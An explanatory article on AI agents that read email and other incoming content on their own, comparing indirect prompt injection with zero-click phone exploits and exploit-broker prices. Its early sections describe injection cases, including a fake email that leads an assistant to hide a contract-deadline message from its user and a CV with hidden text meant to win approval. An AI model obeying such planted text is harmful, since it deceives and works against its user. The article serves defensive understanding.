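# AI agents that read incoming content on their own: attack surface, attacker costs and human checkpoints

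## What does it mean for an agent to read content nobody asked it to open?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read data and take actions over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent with access to a mailbox can search it, read a message, check a date in the calendar, draft a reply and, if its owner allows it, send it. Many agents also keep information from one exchange to the next and make plans towards a goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes both abilities in its definition of an agent.

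In 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer agents that work while the owner is away. Some start at a set time, others when a message arrives. These agents read content that nobody chose for them, including some from strangers. If a stranger's email contains instructions, the agent may follow them.

Phones have had a related problem for longer. Some attacks take over a phone through a message that its owner never opens. FORCEDENTRY, for example, infected iPhones through Apple's iMessage in 2021. These attacks are a useful comparison for agents because they have a known history and a market with published prices.

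### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from ordinary computer security, and a house is enough to illustrate them.

A **threat model** describes who might attack a system, what they can reach, what they want and what resources they have. It helps defenders decide how much protection they need, since a lock that stops a teenager trying door handles may not stop a thief with a drill. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out a threat model for a public contest in attacking agents. Their attacker controls part of one item that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, can see the preceding conversation, and knows exactly which action to make the agent take. They point out that a real attacker would usually know much less and would have to find these things out first.

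A system's **attack surface** is all the places where an outsider's input reaches it. For an agent, that means every mailbox, shared folder, chat channel and web page it reads. Chu argues that each design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges this surface. For example, long-term memory allows a document that an agent reads today to influence what it does in an unrelated session weeks later.

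A **zero-day** is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An **exploit** is a working method of using a flaw. One flaw is often not enough to take control of a device or system, so an **exploit chain** uses several in sequence, much as a burglar might go through an unlatched gate and then a loose window to reach the car keys.

A **one-click attack** works only if the target does something, such as opening a link. A **zero-click attack** works even if the target never acts on the malicious item.

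**Indirect prompt injection** happens when an agent reads content containing planted instructions and follows them against its user's wishes. Suppose a house-sitter is handling a family's post while they are on holiday and finds a note, apparently from them, asking the sitter to leave the spare key under the mat. A sensible sitter would check the handwriting or ring the family, but a language model has much less evidence for judging whether an instruction is genuine.

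### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an office manager asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, the program that calls the model puts the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the text of the emails into that one sequence. The model then computes likely next tokens, one at a time, until the answer is complete.

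Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the value the visitor typed, so the database never runs that value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns security professionals against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate category for instructions and only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that builders should assume the model can be confused and limit what it can do when that happens.

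Developers use tags to mark where the user's words begin and where text from a tool begins, and the system is supposed to give the tool's text less authority. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge where a passage came from more by how it sounds than by its tag.

Some researchers are trying to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself, because ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, does not enforce it. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method in *ASIDE* (2025) rotates that list for every token that belongs to data, so the same word has different numbers in an email than in an instruction.

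Even a perfect mark would leave a problem, because people often want an agent to act on what a message says. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, a help page for the company's personal agent, suggests having Spark help with the task and draft a reply whenever the user's manager emails an action item. The email is data, but it also contains the task. An agent that ignored every request inside an email would be safe from this attack but of little use as an assistant.

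*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem. The term "prompt injection" was then a few months old, and most discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks by someone other than the user. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application retrieves outside material, and that processing a stranger's text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program. They named the attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

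Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways an attacker can deliver the text. The attacker can leave it on a public web page for a search to retrieve (passive delivery), send it, for example in an email that an assistant will process (active delivery), or trick users into pasting it in themselves. Greshake and colleagues already described an assistant that reads email, looks up personal data and sends messages with no person involved, and they urged researchers to study such systems before autonomy grew and human oversight shrank.

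### Four degrees of exposure

Both how a text reaches the agent and how much a person decides before the agent reads it matter. Four arrangements differ in how much the person decides.

| Degree | What starts the reading | Who picks the item | Who picks the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened | A person opens the item and hands it to the agent | The person | The person |
| 2. Fetched | A person asks a question and the agent looks for the answer | The agent | The person |
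| 3. Scheduled | The clock | The agent, under a standing instruction | The person, in advance |
| 4. Triggered | The item's own arrival | The sender, within any filter the person has set | The sender |

Suppose Ana manages the office of a small firm, and a paper supplier she has never dealt with sends her an ordinary email offering a discount. Her AI assistant can read her mailbox, her calendar and the firm's shared files, and it can send mail.

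When the assistant reads only the emails Ana asks it to summarize, she has several chances to keep a malicious one away from it. She may delete an email because the sender is unfamiliar and the subject line is dull. If she opens it, she can read it before deciding whether to ask for a summary, and an odd paragraph addressed to "the assistant" might put her off. But she could miss hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues found in 2023 that text on a web page could steer the model even when it was invisible to the reader.

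**Fetched.** Now Ana asks, "What do I need to answer before lunch?" The assistant searches the mailbox and reads thirty messages, including the supplier's email, which Ana did not select and may not know exists. Unprompted processing begins with this case. The term means that an agent reads an item no person selected, because a schedule, an event or a broader task brought it in.

Ana is at least at her desk to read the answer, but that may not help her much. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary. Most such products keep a log of the agent's actions, but the researchers consider the logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

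Writers on AI security often use "zero-click" for attacks delivered through an item the agent fetches. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, applies the term to an email that does damage only when the recipient later asks Copilot a question. The term is defensible because the recipient never touches the email, but it is looser than the usual sense on phones, where the owner doesn't have to do anything. An attack that depends on the right question can also be delayed for a long time.

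**Scheduled.** Ana likes the summary and schedules it for every day. An OpenAI tutorial teaches this step: the reader asks ChatGPT for a brief on the day's meetings and related emails, then tells it to repeat the brief every weekday at nine. When the supplier's email comes in overnight, the assistant will read it in the morning whether or not Ana is awake. She no longer decides each day whether it's a good time to go through the mail, so if a colleague has just warned her about strange messages, she has to remember to switch the schedule off. In the tutorial, the scheduled version still must not send messages or change events, which is a sensible limit.

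In the final, **triggered** case, Ana tells the assistant to deal with supplier emails as they arrive. When the discount offer comes in at three on Sunday morning, the assistant starts work on it, so the supplier has chosen both what the assistant reads and when. Ana's judgement applies only through the choices she made during set-up: which senders qualify, which tools the assistant may use, and whether it must ask her before sending anything.

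### Which products read on their own in 2026

AI agents that start reading when new content arrives are now an ordinary feature. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, subscribers on most paid plans can have ChatGPT respond to a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel or activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. These tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day per account, far more than most people would look through one by one. Gemini Spark's suggested schedules include a daily look through email, calendar and files, and it also offers "Gmail monitors" that run when a matching message arrives. A user can have up to 50 schedules active at once.

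Office software has the same feature, with more of it already built. Google's *Guide to Starters & Steps in Workspace Studio* lists events that can start a chain of automatic steps, some of which use the Gemini model to summarise, decide or draft. A new email can start the chain, and the user can set it to respond to any email or only to those that match a filter. A response to an online form can also start it, and Google supports anonymous forms. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a trigger sends the agent a single message with information about the event, which can also include instructions on how to respond, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. One Microsoft training course, *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, has students build a trigger for new mail in an Outlook inbox. In another, they build a hiring agent that detects incoming résumés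 and processes the attachments by itself. David C uses almost the same case to explain indirect prompt injection, with a job candidate who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's system will approve it.

Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from April, presented runs of the company's coding agent that start on a schedule, on an event or on a call from another program. When such a call includes text, Anthropic wraps the text in a label that marks it as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions inside it unless the owner's saved prompt overrides this. The precaution is useful, but the label is itself text in the same sequence, so its protection depends on how reliably the model follows it.

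The products differ more in what a person has to do afterwards. A ChatGPT scheduled task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, and if so, it waits. For agents that companies build for their staff, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Always ask" as the default for such actions and "Never ask" as an option in some apps. Google's Workspace Studio has a step that drafts an email for the user to send. Microsoft tells builders that each action of an autonomous agent needs credentials that require no user input. In Anthropic's cloud runs, a second model usually decides whether to approve an action, and a person steps in for certain actions or after repeated refusals. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may not be able to stop an unintended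 action.

These approvals all apply to actions. Once someone has set up the trigger, the agent reads incoming content without anyone approving it, so a stranger's text may already have shaped the agent's request for permission by the time a person sees it.

Google would object to some of this description. It says Gemini does not read emails "indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. That is fair with respect to the standing instruction, which somebody wrote and could have made narrow. But a person can also direct an agent to read everything. In *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a TechRadar journalist let ChatGPT watch all incoming mail and interrupt only when a message created a real obligation.

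An agent like Ana's differs from a phone in three ways that matter to an attacker. First, more kinds of input can work as an attack. Plain sentences in an email, a form or a shared file can influence the agent, whereas an attack on a phone needs a flaw in the software that handles the message. Second, the attacker's costs are different. Working phone exploits are scarce enough to support exploit brokers, companies that buy them from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. An email to an agent costs almost nothing to send, although finding words that work may be expensive. Third, there are fewer human checkpoints, points at which a person must open, approve or review something before or after the agent acts. Going from a one-click to a zero-click attack on a phone removes a single tap. Ana first stopped choosing which emails her assistant reads, then stopped choosing when it reads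 them, and if she sets it to "Never ask", she will also stop reviewing its replies before they are sent.

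## How did phones become attackable without a click, and what did hardening change?

In 2016, phone spyware still depended on the owner tapping a link that attackers had texted them. By 2021, the Israeli company NSO Group was selling governments a way into iPhones that needed no action from the owner. That year, Beer and Groß of Google's Project Zero, which looks for serious flaws in widely used software, published an analysis of one of these attacks. They noted that even people who are good at spotting suspicious links wouldn't know they were under attack.

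### Why a phone decodes a message before anyone looks at it

A photo is sent as compressed data, which a program called a decoder must turn into pixels before a phone can show it. Messaging apps often do this as soon as the message arrives, so that the picture is ready when the owner opens the conversation. In 2021 iMessage also edited GIFs, which are short animations, before displaying them, because Apple wanted them to loop forever instead of playing once.

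This is convenient, but it means the decoder has to process files from strangers, including files built to break it. Anyone who knows a phone number or an Apple account name can send an iMessage to it.

Decoders do break, because image formats are complicated, some are decades old, and programmers wrote many of the decoders in languages that don't check whether a program stays within the memory it has set aside. A file with misleading numbers can make such a decoder write past the end of that memory and overwrite something else. Usually the program just crashes, but a skilled attacker can control what gets overwritten and eventually make the phone run the attacker's own instructions.

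### FORCEDENTRY

In *FORCEDENTRY* (2021), Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues described an attack they had found on a Saudi activist's phone. They work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware. The attack had installed Pegasus, NSO's spyware, and also worked against Macs and Apple Watches. Citizen Lab gave Project Zero a sample, which let Beer and Groß reconstruct the steps.

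The attack began with a file whose name ended in ".gif". To make a GIF loop, the phone only needed to copy the file and change one setting, which seems to be what Apple's programmers intended. But the function they used decoded the whole image and redrew it into a new file, so the phone fully processed a stranger's picture well before the message appeared on the screen.

The file wasn't a GIF, though. Apple's image software ignores a file's name and guesses the format from the contents. That's normally helpful, because people often mislabel files, but here it let the sender pick the decoder. Beer and Groß found that a message could reach more than 20 image decoders this way, some for very obscure formats, with probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code between them.

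NSO chose PDF, which can contain images in a format called JBIG2. The format dates from the late 1990s, and office scanners used it to turn black-and-white documents into very small files. JBIG2 stores one picture of, say, the letter "e" and reuses it wherever a similar shape occurs on the page. It can then correct small differences by combining two sets of pixels using logical rules such as "black only if both are black".

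Apple's JBIG2 decoder contained an arithmetic mistake. When it counted the stored shapes it needed, the total could pass the largest number it had room for and start again from near zero. The decoder then set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it. After that, drawing commands that should have affected only the page could read and change other parts of the program's memory.

At this point an attacker would normally run a small program to find their way around the memory, but JBIG2 has no way to run programs. Its rules for combining pixels, however, are the same logical operations that engineers use to build processors. With more than 70,000 drawing commands, NSO's developers assembled a simple computer that could add, compare and search memory, and that existed only while the phone was decoding one picture. They used it to start the next stage, breaking out of the restricted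 process in which the decoder ran. Beer and Groß called the attack "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen". They had previously thought that only a handful of states could build something like it.

### What Apple changed, and what attackers did next

In 2020, Apple introduced BlastDoor in iOS 14 to defend against attacks of this general kind. BlastDoor is a sandbox for incoming messages, a compartment from which a program can reach very little of the rest of the phone. An attacker who takes over a decoder inside it still has to find a way out. But the step that made GIFs loop ran outside BlastDoor, in a less restricted process, and FORCEDENTRY got in through that step.

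Apple fixed the arithmetic mistake on 13 September 2021, the day Citizen Lab published its report. That fix alone would have let strangers keep sending files to the decoders for all the other formats, so Apple also changed how incoming files reach the decoders. In iOS 15, released a week later, the phone decodes GIFs entirely inside BlastDoor. For phones still on iOS 14, a smaller change in October reduced the number of formats that the process outside BlastDoor would accept. These changes probably protected phones more than the fix did, because they also guarded against undiscovered mistakes in those decoders. An AI agent can't be protected as easily by restricting formats, because its job is to read plain language.

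Within two years attackers had another route to an image decoder. On 7 September 2023 Apple issued an emergency update against BLASTPASS, an attack that Citizen Lab had caught targeting an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. It worked on the latest version of iOS without any action by the victim. This time the message carried a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file airlines use for boarding passes. The pass contained an image with a name ending in ".png" that was really in WebP format. Beer noted in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* that NSO had again used a mislabelled image in an iMessage attachment to reach a flaw in a slightly obscure compression format.

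The WebP image only triggered the memory error, and the attackers had put the rest of the exploit elsewhere in the file. Beer had first guessed, wrongly, that the image would contain another improvised computer.

The samples Beer obtained with the help of Amnesty International's Security Lab indicated that the phone decoded the images inside BlastDoor and that the attackers had written their code to run there. Other researchers had suggested that the Wallet pass was a trick to get the image decoded outside BlastDoor, as in 2021. Apple had made NSO start from inside the sandbox, but NSO had found a way to attack from there too.

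In late 2024, Beer received more crash records. Two of them strongly indicated that BlastDoor had a gap again, because a message could also trigger the WebP flaw outside it, in the Messages app itself. These attempts dated from November 2023, two months after Apple had fixed the flaw, so the attackers were either hoping to find phones without the update or knew that they had found some.

In 2022, between FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS, Apple added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who have reason to expect spyware. It blocks most types of message attachment and switches off some web features. This applies the approach of the 2021 changes much more widely, keeping files away from decoders so that attackers can't use them to exploit the decoders. However, it makes the phone less useful, and owners won't think to turn it on unless they know they are at risk.

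Apple has also tried to make memory errors less useful to attackers. Its engineers can have the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, add a check that stops the program from writing outside its own space. Newer Apple devices also have a protection in the chip, called MIE. It resembles memory tagging, in which the hardware labels each block of memory and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong label. The best public evidence on how well these protections work comes from an attack on a Google phone.

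### The Pixel chain

In January 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) published a complete zero-click attack on the Pixel 9. The team wanted to find out whether anyone but the best-funded attackers could still build one, which phone makers and security specialists had doubted.

The attack arrives as an audio message. Google Messages transcribes these automatically, so the phone decodes a stranger's audio file before the owner opens anything. On the Pixel 9, a second process also decodes incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable. Google Project Zero attributes this exposure to AI features that phone makers have added over the past few years to help people search and understand their messages, because analysing a message efficiently often means decoding its media early. In the last post of the series, Project Zero warned that the spread of such features could greatly increase phones'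 zero-click attack surface.

The flaw was in an ordinary Dolby audio decoder, not in the AI model, but the transcription feature made the phone run that decoder on all incoming audio. Dolby's formats are mostly for films and television, and Android phones can't record in them. A voice message would therefore almost never need this decoder, but the phone tried every decoder it had. As with the office scanner format, incoming messages could reach a decoder they rarely needed. Project Zero recommends putting such decoders out of reach of incoming messages.

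The attack needed only two flaws. The Dolby flaw gave control of the decoder, and a flaw in a driver (software that operates a piece of hardware) gave control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. After several weeks of preparation, the researchers found the Dolby flaw in less than two days and the driver flaw in less than one. They estimate that exploiting the Dolby flaw took eight person-weeks and a basic driver exploit took three weeks.

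Two gaps in the Pixel 9's defenses shortened the work. The phone lacked a restriction on the decoder process that several other Android phones had, and Project Zero thinks this saved at least a month. Another protection, which places the kernel at an unpredictable position in memory, doesn't work properly on Pixels because of a problem known since 2016. That saved about six more weeks. With both protections working, the job would have taken nearly twice as long, and the researchers say they might not have pursued the driver at all. These are estimates by unusually skilled people about their own work, so most attackers would need more time, though companies that sell spyware to governments can also hire skilled people.

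iPhones and Macs use the same Dolby decoder, but Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on them. Apple had built the decoder with the compiler check, which stops it from writing outside its space. Apple's chip protection alone would not have been enough, because the decoder manages its own memory in a way that bypasses that protection. It would, however, have made a flaw like the one in the driver harder to exploit. Pixels have had memory tagging since the Pixel 8, but Google leaves it off unless the owner turns on the Advanced Protection setting.

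The fixes were slow. Project Zero told Dolby about the flaw in June 2025. Samsung was the first phone maker to send customers a fix, 139 days later. Pixel owners got theirs 54 days after that, when the flaw had been public for 82 days.

Google's ratings of the two flaws are part of the explanation. It rated the Dolby flaw "moderate" because an attacker who controlled the decoder would still be confined to a restricted process. It initially rated the driver flaw "moderate" too, partly because an attacker could not reach it from an ordinary app. Each rating made sense only if the other flaw didn't exist. Samsung rated the Dolby flaw critical, and Google has since changed its rules so that it will rate similar flaws critical too.

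Google Project Zero's follow-up, *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 10*, found that the Dolby part of the chain needed only fairly simple changes to work on the newer phone. The second part used a flaw in a different driver, which Google fixed in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Google Project Zero details zero-click exploit chain for Pixel 10 devices*.

### Who was attacked in 2026

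Project Zero attacked its own test phones, whereas Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes an attack on a member of Serbia's student protest movement. Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, examined the student's iPhone and found strong evidence that Pegasus had been on it in December 2025 and January 2026. The spyware had arrived through a zero-click attack on iMessage.

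The investigation started with a warning from Apple, which notifies people when it believes that spyware operators have targeted them. European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) quotes a Citizen Lab researcher as saying that phone users have no other way to find out for themselves. The SHARE Foundation knows of at least 14 recent targets in Serbia. For 11 of the devices, the only evidence is Apple's notification, according to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia*, so investigators presume an infection but haven't confirmed one. In October, Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* added a confirmed case, Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the students.

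Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed this vulnerability by iOS 18.4.1, which was released in April 2025, about eight months before the student's phone was infected. The most likely explanation is that the phone was running old software. If so, an update would have stopped the attack. Citizen Lab doesn't say this explicitly, but it urges everyone to keep their devices updated and people at risk to turn on Lockdown Mode.

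The year's other big case involved advertising. When someone opens a web page with targeted ads, companies bid for the space in a split-second auction that gives bidders information about the visitor and the device. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* describes how an Israeli company, Discover-Tech, used these auctions to profile millions of people and to deliver spyware from another Israeli company, Candiru, to a few selected targets at the Al Jazeera news network. Citizen Lab says this is the first technical demonstration of targeted ads being used for zero-click infections outside a laboratory.

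Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, explains that a device could become infected as soon as it displayed a malicious ad. The victim had to visit a web page, but it could be an ordinary one, and ignoring the ad was no protection.

The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) reports at least 45 infected devices. They were infected in 2024 and 2025, according to a CBC News report quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026). Smalley writes of 45 journalists, which may be a mistake, since one person can have several devices. The devices were computers, not phones, according to Eldin's *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera’s Computers* (2026).

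So Al Jazeera isn't strictly a phone case, but it matters for phones because Discover-Tech's ads also appeared in iPhone and Android apps, and on nearly 200,000 websites within four months. An attacker who uses iMessage needs the victim's number or account name, while one who uses advertising can find the victim with help from the auction system.

Eldin reports that Al Jazeera's security team noticed the intrusion first and called in Citizen Lab. After the investigation became public, Google and other large platforms blocked Discover-Tech.

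### Is there really no defence?

Beer and Groß wrote in 2021 that a zero-click exploit is "a weapon against which there is no defense", short of not using a device. They were writing about the phone's user, for whom this was close to true, and being careful still doesn't help much. Eldin, who used to work at Al Jazeera, points out that newsroom security training teaches people to avoid strange links, which was useless against an ad that only had to load.

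But it was too strong as a general claim, and it looks weaker now. The clearest counterexample is the Dolby flaw, which gave Project Zero control of the decoder on a Pixel but not on an iPhone, because of a check Apple had added when it built the software. Apple's 2021 changes also blocked the route that FORCEDENTRY used, as well as access to a lot of other old code. Project Zero itself now sounds less fatalistic. Its 2026 series ends with steps phone makers can take, such as exposing less code to incoming messages, testing regularly that protections work and shipping fixes faster.

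Owners can also do more than in 2021. They can turn on Lockdown Mode and install updates promptly. Prompt updates would have protected them against the BLASTPASS attempts of November 2023 and probably would have protected the Serbian student's phone. But owners still have to wait for a fix to be released. Pixel owners who installed every update on the day it came out were exposed to the Dolby flaw for more than six months after Dolby learned of it.

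It's hard to say how much these changes have reduced successful attacks, because investigators see only the attacks that someone catches, and nobody publishes a count of the ones that failed. Attackers still use links, which is some indirect evidence of a reduction. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes a human rights lawyer in Pakistan who received a link over WhatsApp in the summer of 2025, which Amnesty attributes to Predator, a rival of Pegasus. In November 2026 the advertising security company Confiant reported on ads that lead to a page which can compromise an iPhone, but only if the owner opens the page and the phone runs a vulnerable version of iOS.

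Many attackers still send links, even though a link alerts the target and often fails. Links may work well enough on some attackers' targets, but fewer attackers would probably use them if zero-click attacks were cheap and plentiful. The prices that exploit brokers publish are more direct evidence of how scarce zero-click attacks are.

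## What do exploit prices reveal about attackers?

In September 2023, a Russian exploit broker called Operation Zero announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits. About two months later, it agreed to pay $2 million for a stolen hacking tool. Both figures appear in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court documents. The $2 million is better evidence of what exploits sell for because a buyer and a seller agreed on it, whereas a broker can advertise $20 million without ever paying it.

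Exploit prices roughly indicate who can afford to attack a phone and whose phone is worth the money. But most of the well-known prices are only offers, because brokers advertise what they will pay and keep their actual purchases secret.

### How brokers work

A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone can report it to the manufacturer, which may pay a reward, or sell it to someone who wants to use it. The researcher may not know anyone at an intelligence agency, so a broker finds the buyer and takes a commission. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of press reports, leaks and court records, puts the usual commission at 15 to 17 percent. In 2012, a broker known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000. At a 15 percent commission, the broker would have kept $37,500 and the developer $212,500.

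An exploit loses most of its value when the manufacturer fixes the flaw, but a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, found that zero-days can survive for years and treated them as lasting assets. Brokers therefore have a strong reason not to report flaws to manufacturers. The US government sanctioned the broker Operation Zero in February 2026. According to the Treasury Department's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026), the company does not tell software makers about the flaws it buys. It has advertised that it sells only to customers outside NATO. The Treasury says it has also tried to develop ways to extract the personal information that people upload to AI applications.

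A buyer still risks someone else reporting the flaw soon after the sale, so contracts often spread out the payments. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose internal files leaked in 2015, bought an Adobe Flash exploit for $45,000, with half due up front and the rest in two monthly payments. Some sellers rent out a flaw instead of selling it. Antipov (2026), in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*, reports on a court dispute over a rented iPhone flaw that its finders never disclosed to Apple.

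### What raises a price

In the 2000s, the security researcher Charlie Miller offered a Linux exploit to US government agencies and found that one flaw can have several prices. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) explains such differences by separating the cost of producing an exploit from its price. The price depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the sale is exclusive, what legal and disclosure risks it carries, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to get the same result. The cost of finding the flaw limits supply but doesn't set the price by itself.

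Buyers pay the most for a complete exploit chain that works remotely and requires no action by the target. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense offered $3 million to $5 million for exploits against WhatsApp or iMessage, but at most $3.5 million for Safari and $3 million for Chrome. A message reaches the phone directly, whereas a browser exploit works only if the target loads a page. The products differ in other ways too, so the price gap is only a rough measure of how much more buyers will pay for an exploit that doesn't need a click.

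Reliability matters because a failed attempt wastes an opportunity and may leave a trace, such as the crash records that led Beer to some of the attacks on iMessage. Persistence, the spyware's ability to survive a restart of the phone, also costs extra. Intellexa, which sells Predator, charged €3 million for it, according to leaked documents in the compilation.

Buyers want exclusivity partly to avoid detection. If ten customers use the same exploit, one careless customer can get it noticed, and the manufacturer's fix then stops it working for all ten. Hacking Team paid between $39,000 and $45,000 for each of three Flash exploits that the seller remained free to sell to others. It paid $80,500 for an exclusive exploit against Adobe Reader. Again, these are different products, but the exclusive one cost more, as one would expect.

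### Advertised offers

None of the figures below is a record of a sale. The Crowdfense figures come from Pesoli and colleagues, the Operation Zero figure comes from Zero Day, and the Zerodium figures come from the compilation. Zerodium was the first broker to publish a full price chart.

| Date | Broker | What it wanted | Advertised payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Full iPhone chain | $500,000, temporarily $1 million |
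| November 2015 | Zerodium | Full Android chain | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | Full iPhone chain | $1.5 million |
| August 2017 | Zerodium | Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Full Android chain | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Certain mobile phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone zero-days | $5 million to $7 million |
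| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android zero-days | Up to $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million |

Between 2015 and 2024, the top price for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 to $7 million, excluding Zerodium's promotion and Operation Zero's much higher figure. People in the industry attribute the rise to hardening, which has made exploits more complicated and slower to write. This fits Project Zero's experience with the Pixel 9, where two missing protections saved the researchers months of work.

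These numbers don't prove that hardening is the whole explanation, though. More governments may have wanted phone exploits, and brokers may have competed harder for the same few researchers. A large advertised maximum also gives the broker free publicity among journalists and sellers, and the broker decides afterwards whether a particular exploit deserves that amount.

The compilation gives no source for its claim that brokers usually pay 30 to 70 percent of what they advertise. Hacking Team's leaked files show that it negotiated the Adobe Reader exploit down from $100,000 to $80,500 and a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, discounts of about 20 and 37 percent. But these discounts are from sellers' asking prices, so they are weak evidence of how far brokers' advertised offers exceed what they pay.

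### The Williams case

The best public record of recent sales comes from the crimes of Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager of Trenchant. The company finds zero-days and builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) identifies the defence contractor L3Harris as Trenchant's owner. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight tools from Trenchant's secure network and sold them to Operation Zero for cryptocurrency.

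Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The judge also ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million. The Treasury announced its sanctions the same day.

Williams's contracts for eight exploits promised more than $4 million in total, or over $500,000 per tool. The Department of Justice explains that each contract provided for a payment at the sale and further payments for support, such as an updated exploit if the software's maker fixed the flaw. Williams had collected roughly $1.3 million by the time the FBI intervened. People often summarise the case as $1.3 million for eight exploits, or $162,500 each, but that figure is not the price per exploit because it leaves out promised payments he had not yet received.

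Individual prices varied widely around that average. Zero Day gives the prices of three of the tools, which the court documents call only "Items". Item 1 sold in 2022 for $240,000, with further payment due once the broker had confirmed that it worked. Item 2 was the $2 million tool. Item 8 sold for $500,000 in June 2025, with $300,000 due that month and the rest in two later payments. Williams sent the code for Item 8 a few days before meeting the FBI agents who were investigating the thefts.

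Comparing the $162,500 average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer, as the compilation does, is a poor way to prove that brokers pay far less than they advertise. Prosecutors have never said what software the tools attacked, so they may not have been phone exploits. The Justice Department calls them "components", and a single component would normally cost less than a complete chain. All three known prices would also fit within the range Operation Zero advertised. Still, nothing in the case suggests that anyone has ever received $20 million.

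Sales with a known price are much smaller than the top offers:

| Year | What was for sale | Agreed price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux exploit | $50,000 | The seller's own account |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | $250,000 | Press report |
| 2014 | Windows exploit, exclusive | $95,000 | Leaked files |
| 2016 | Method for unlocking an iPhone 5C | $900,000 | Press report |
| 2022 | Williams, Item 1 | $240,000, plus later payments | Court documents |
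| 2023 | Williams, Item 2 | $2 million | Court documents |
| 2025 | Williams, Item 8 | $500,000 | Court documents |

The FBI bought the iPhone 5C method for a phone it already had, so this was a very different product from a zero-click attack. The table probably also leaves out the largest sales, since the buyers of the best exploits have the most to lose from publicity.

Williams told the FBI that two of the tools, Items 1 and 3, were worth about $35 million. Prosecutors later used this figure for Trenchant's loss, but the court ordered $10 million in restitution to Trenchant and its parent company, as Zero Day reported. Both amounts are far more than Operation Zero promised for all eight tools, probably because Trenchant could sell the same tool to several governments and support it for years, while a thief can't offer much of a guarantee.

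The case also shows how hard it is to keep an exploit exclusive, because the original owner can't control who gets the code once a broker has it. Williams kept selling to Operation Zero after learning that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the same code. The Treasury says that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user and that its customers could use such tools for ransomware.

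### What one more target costs

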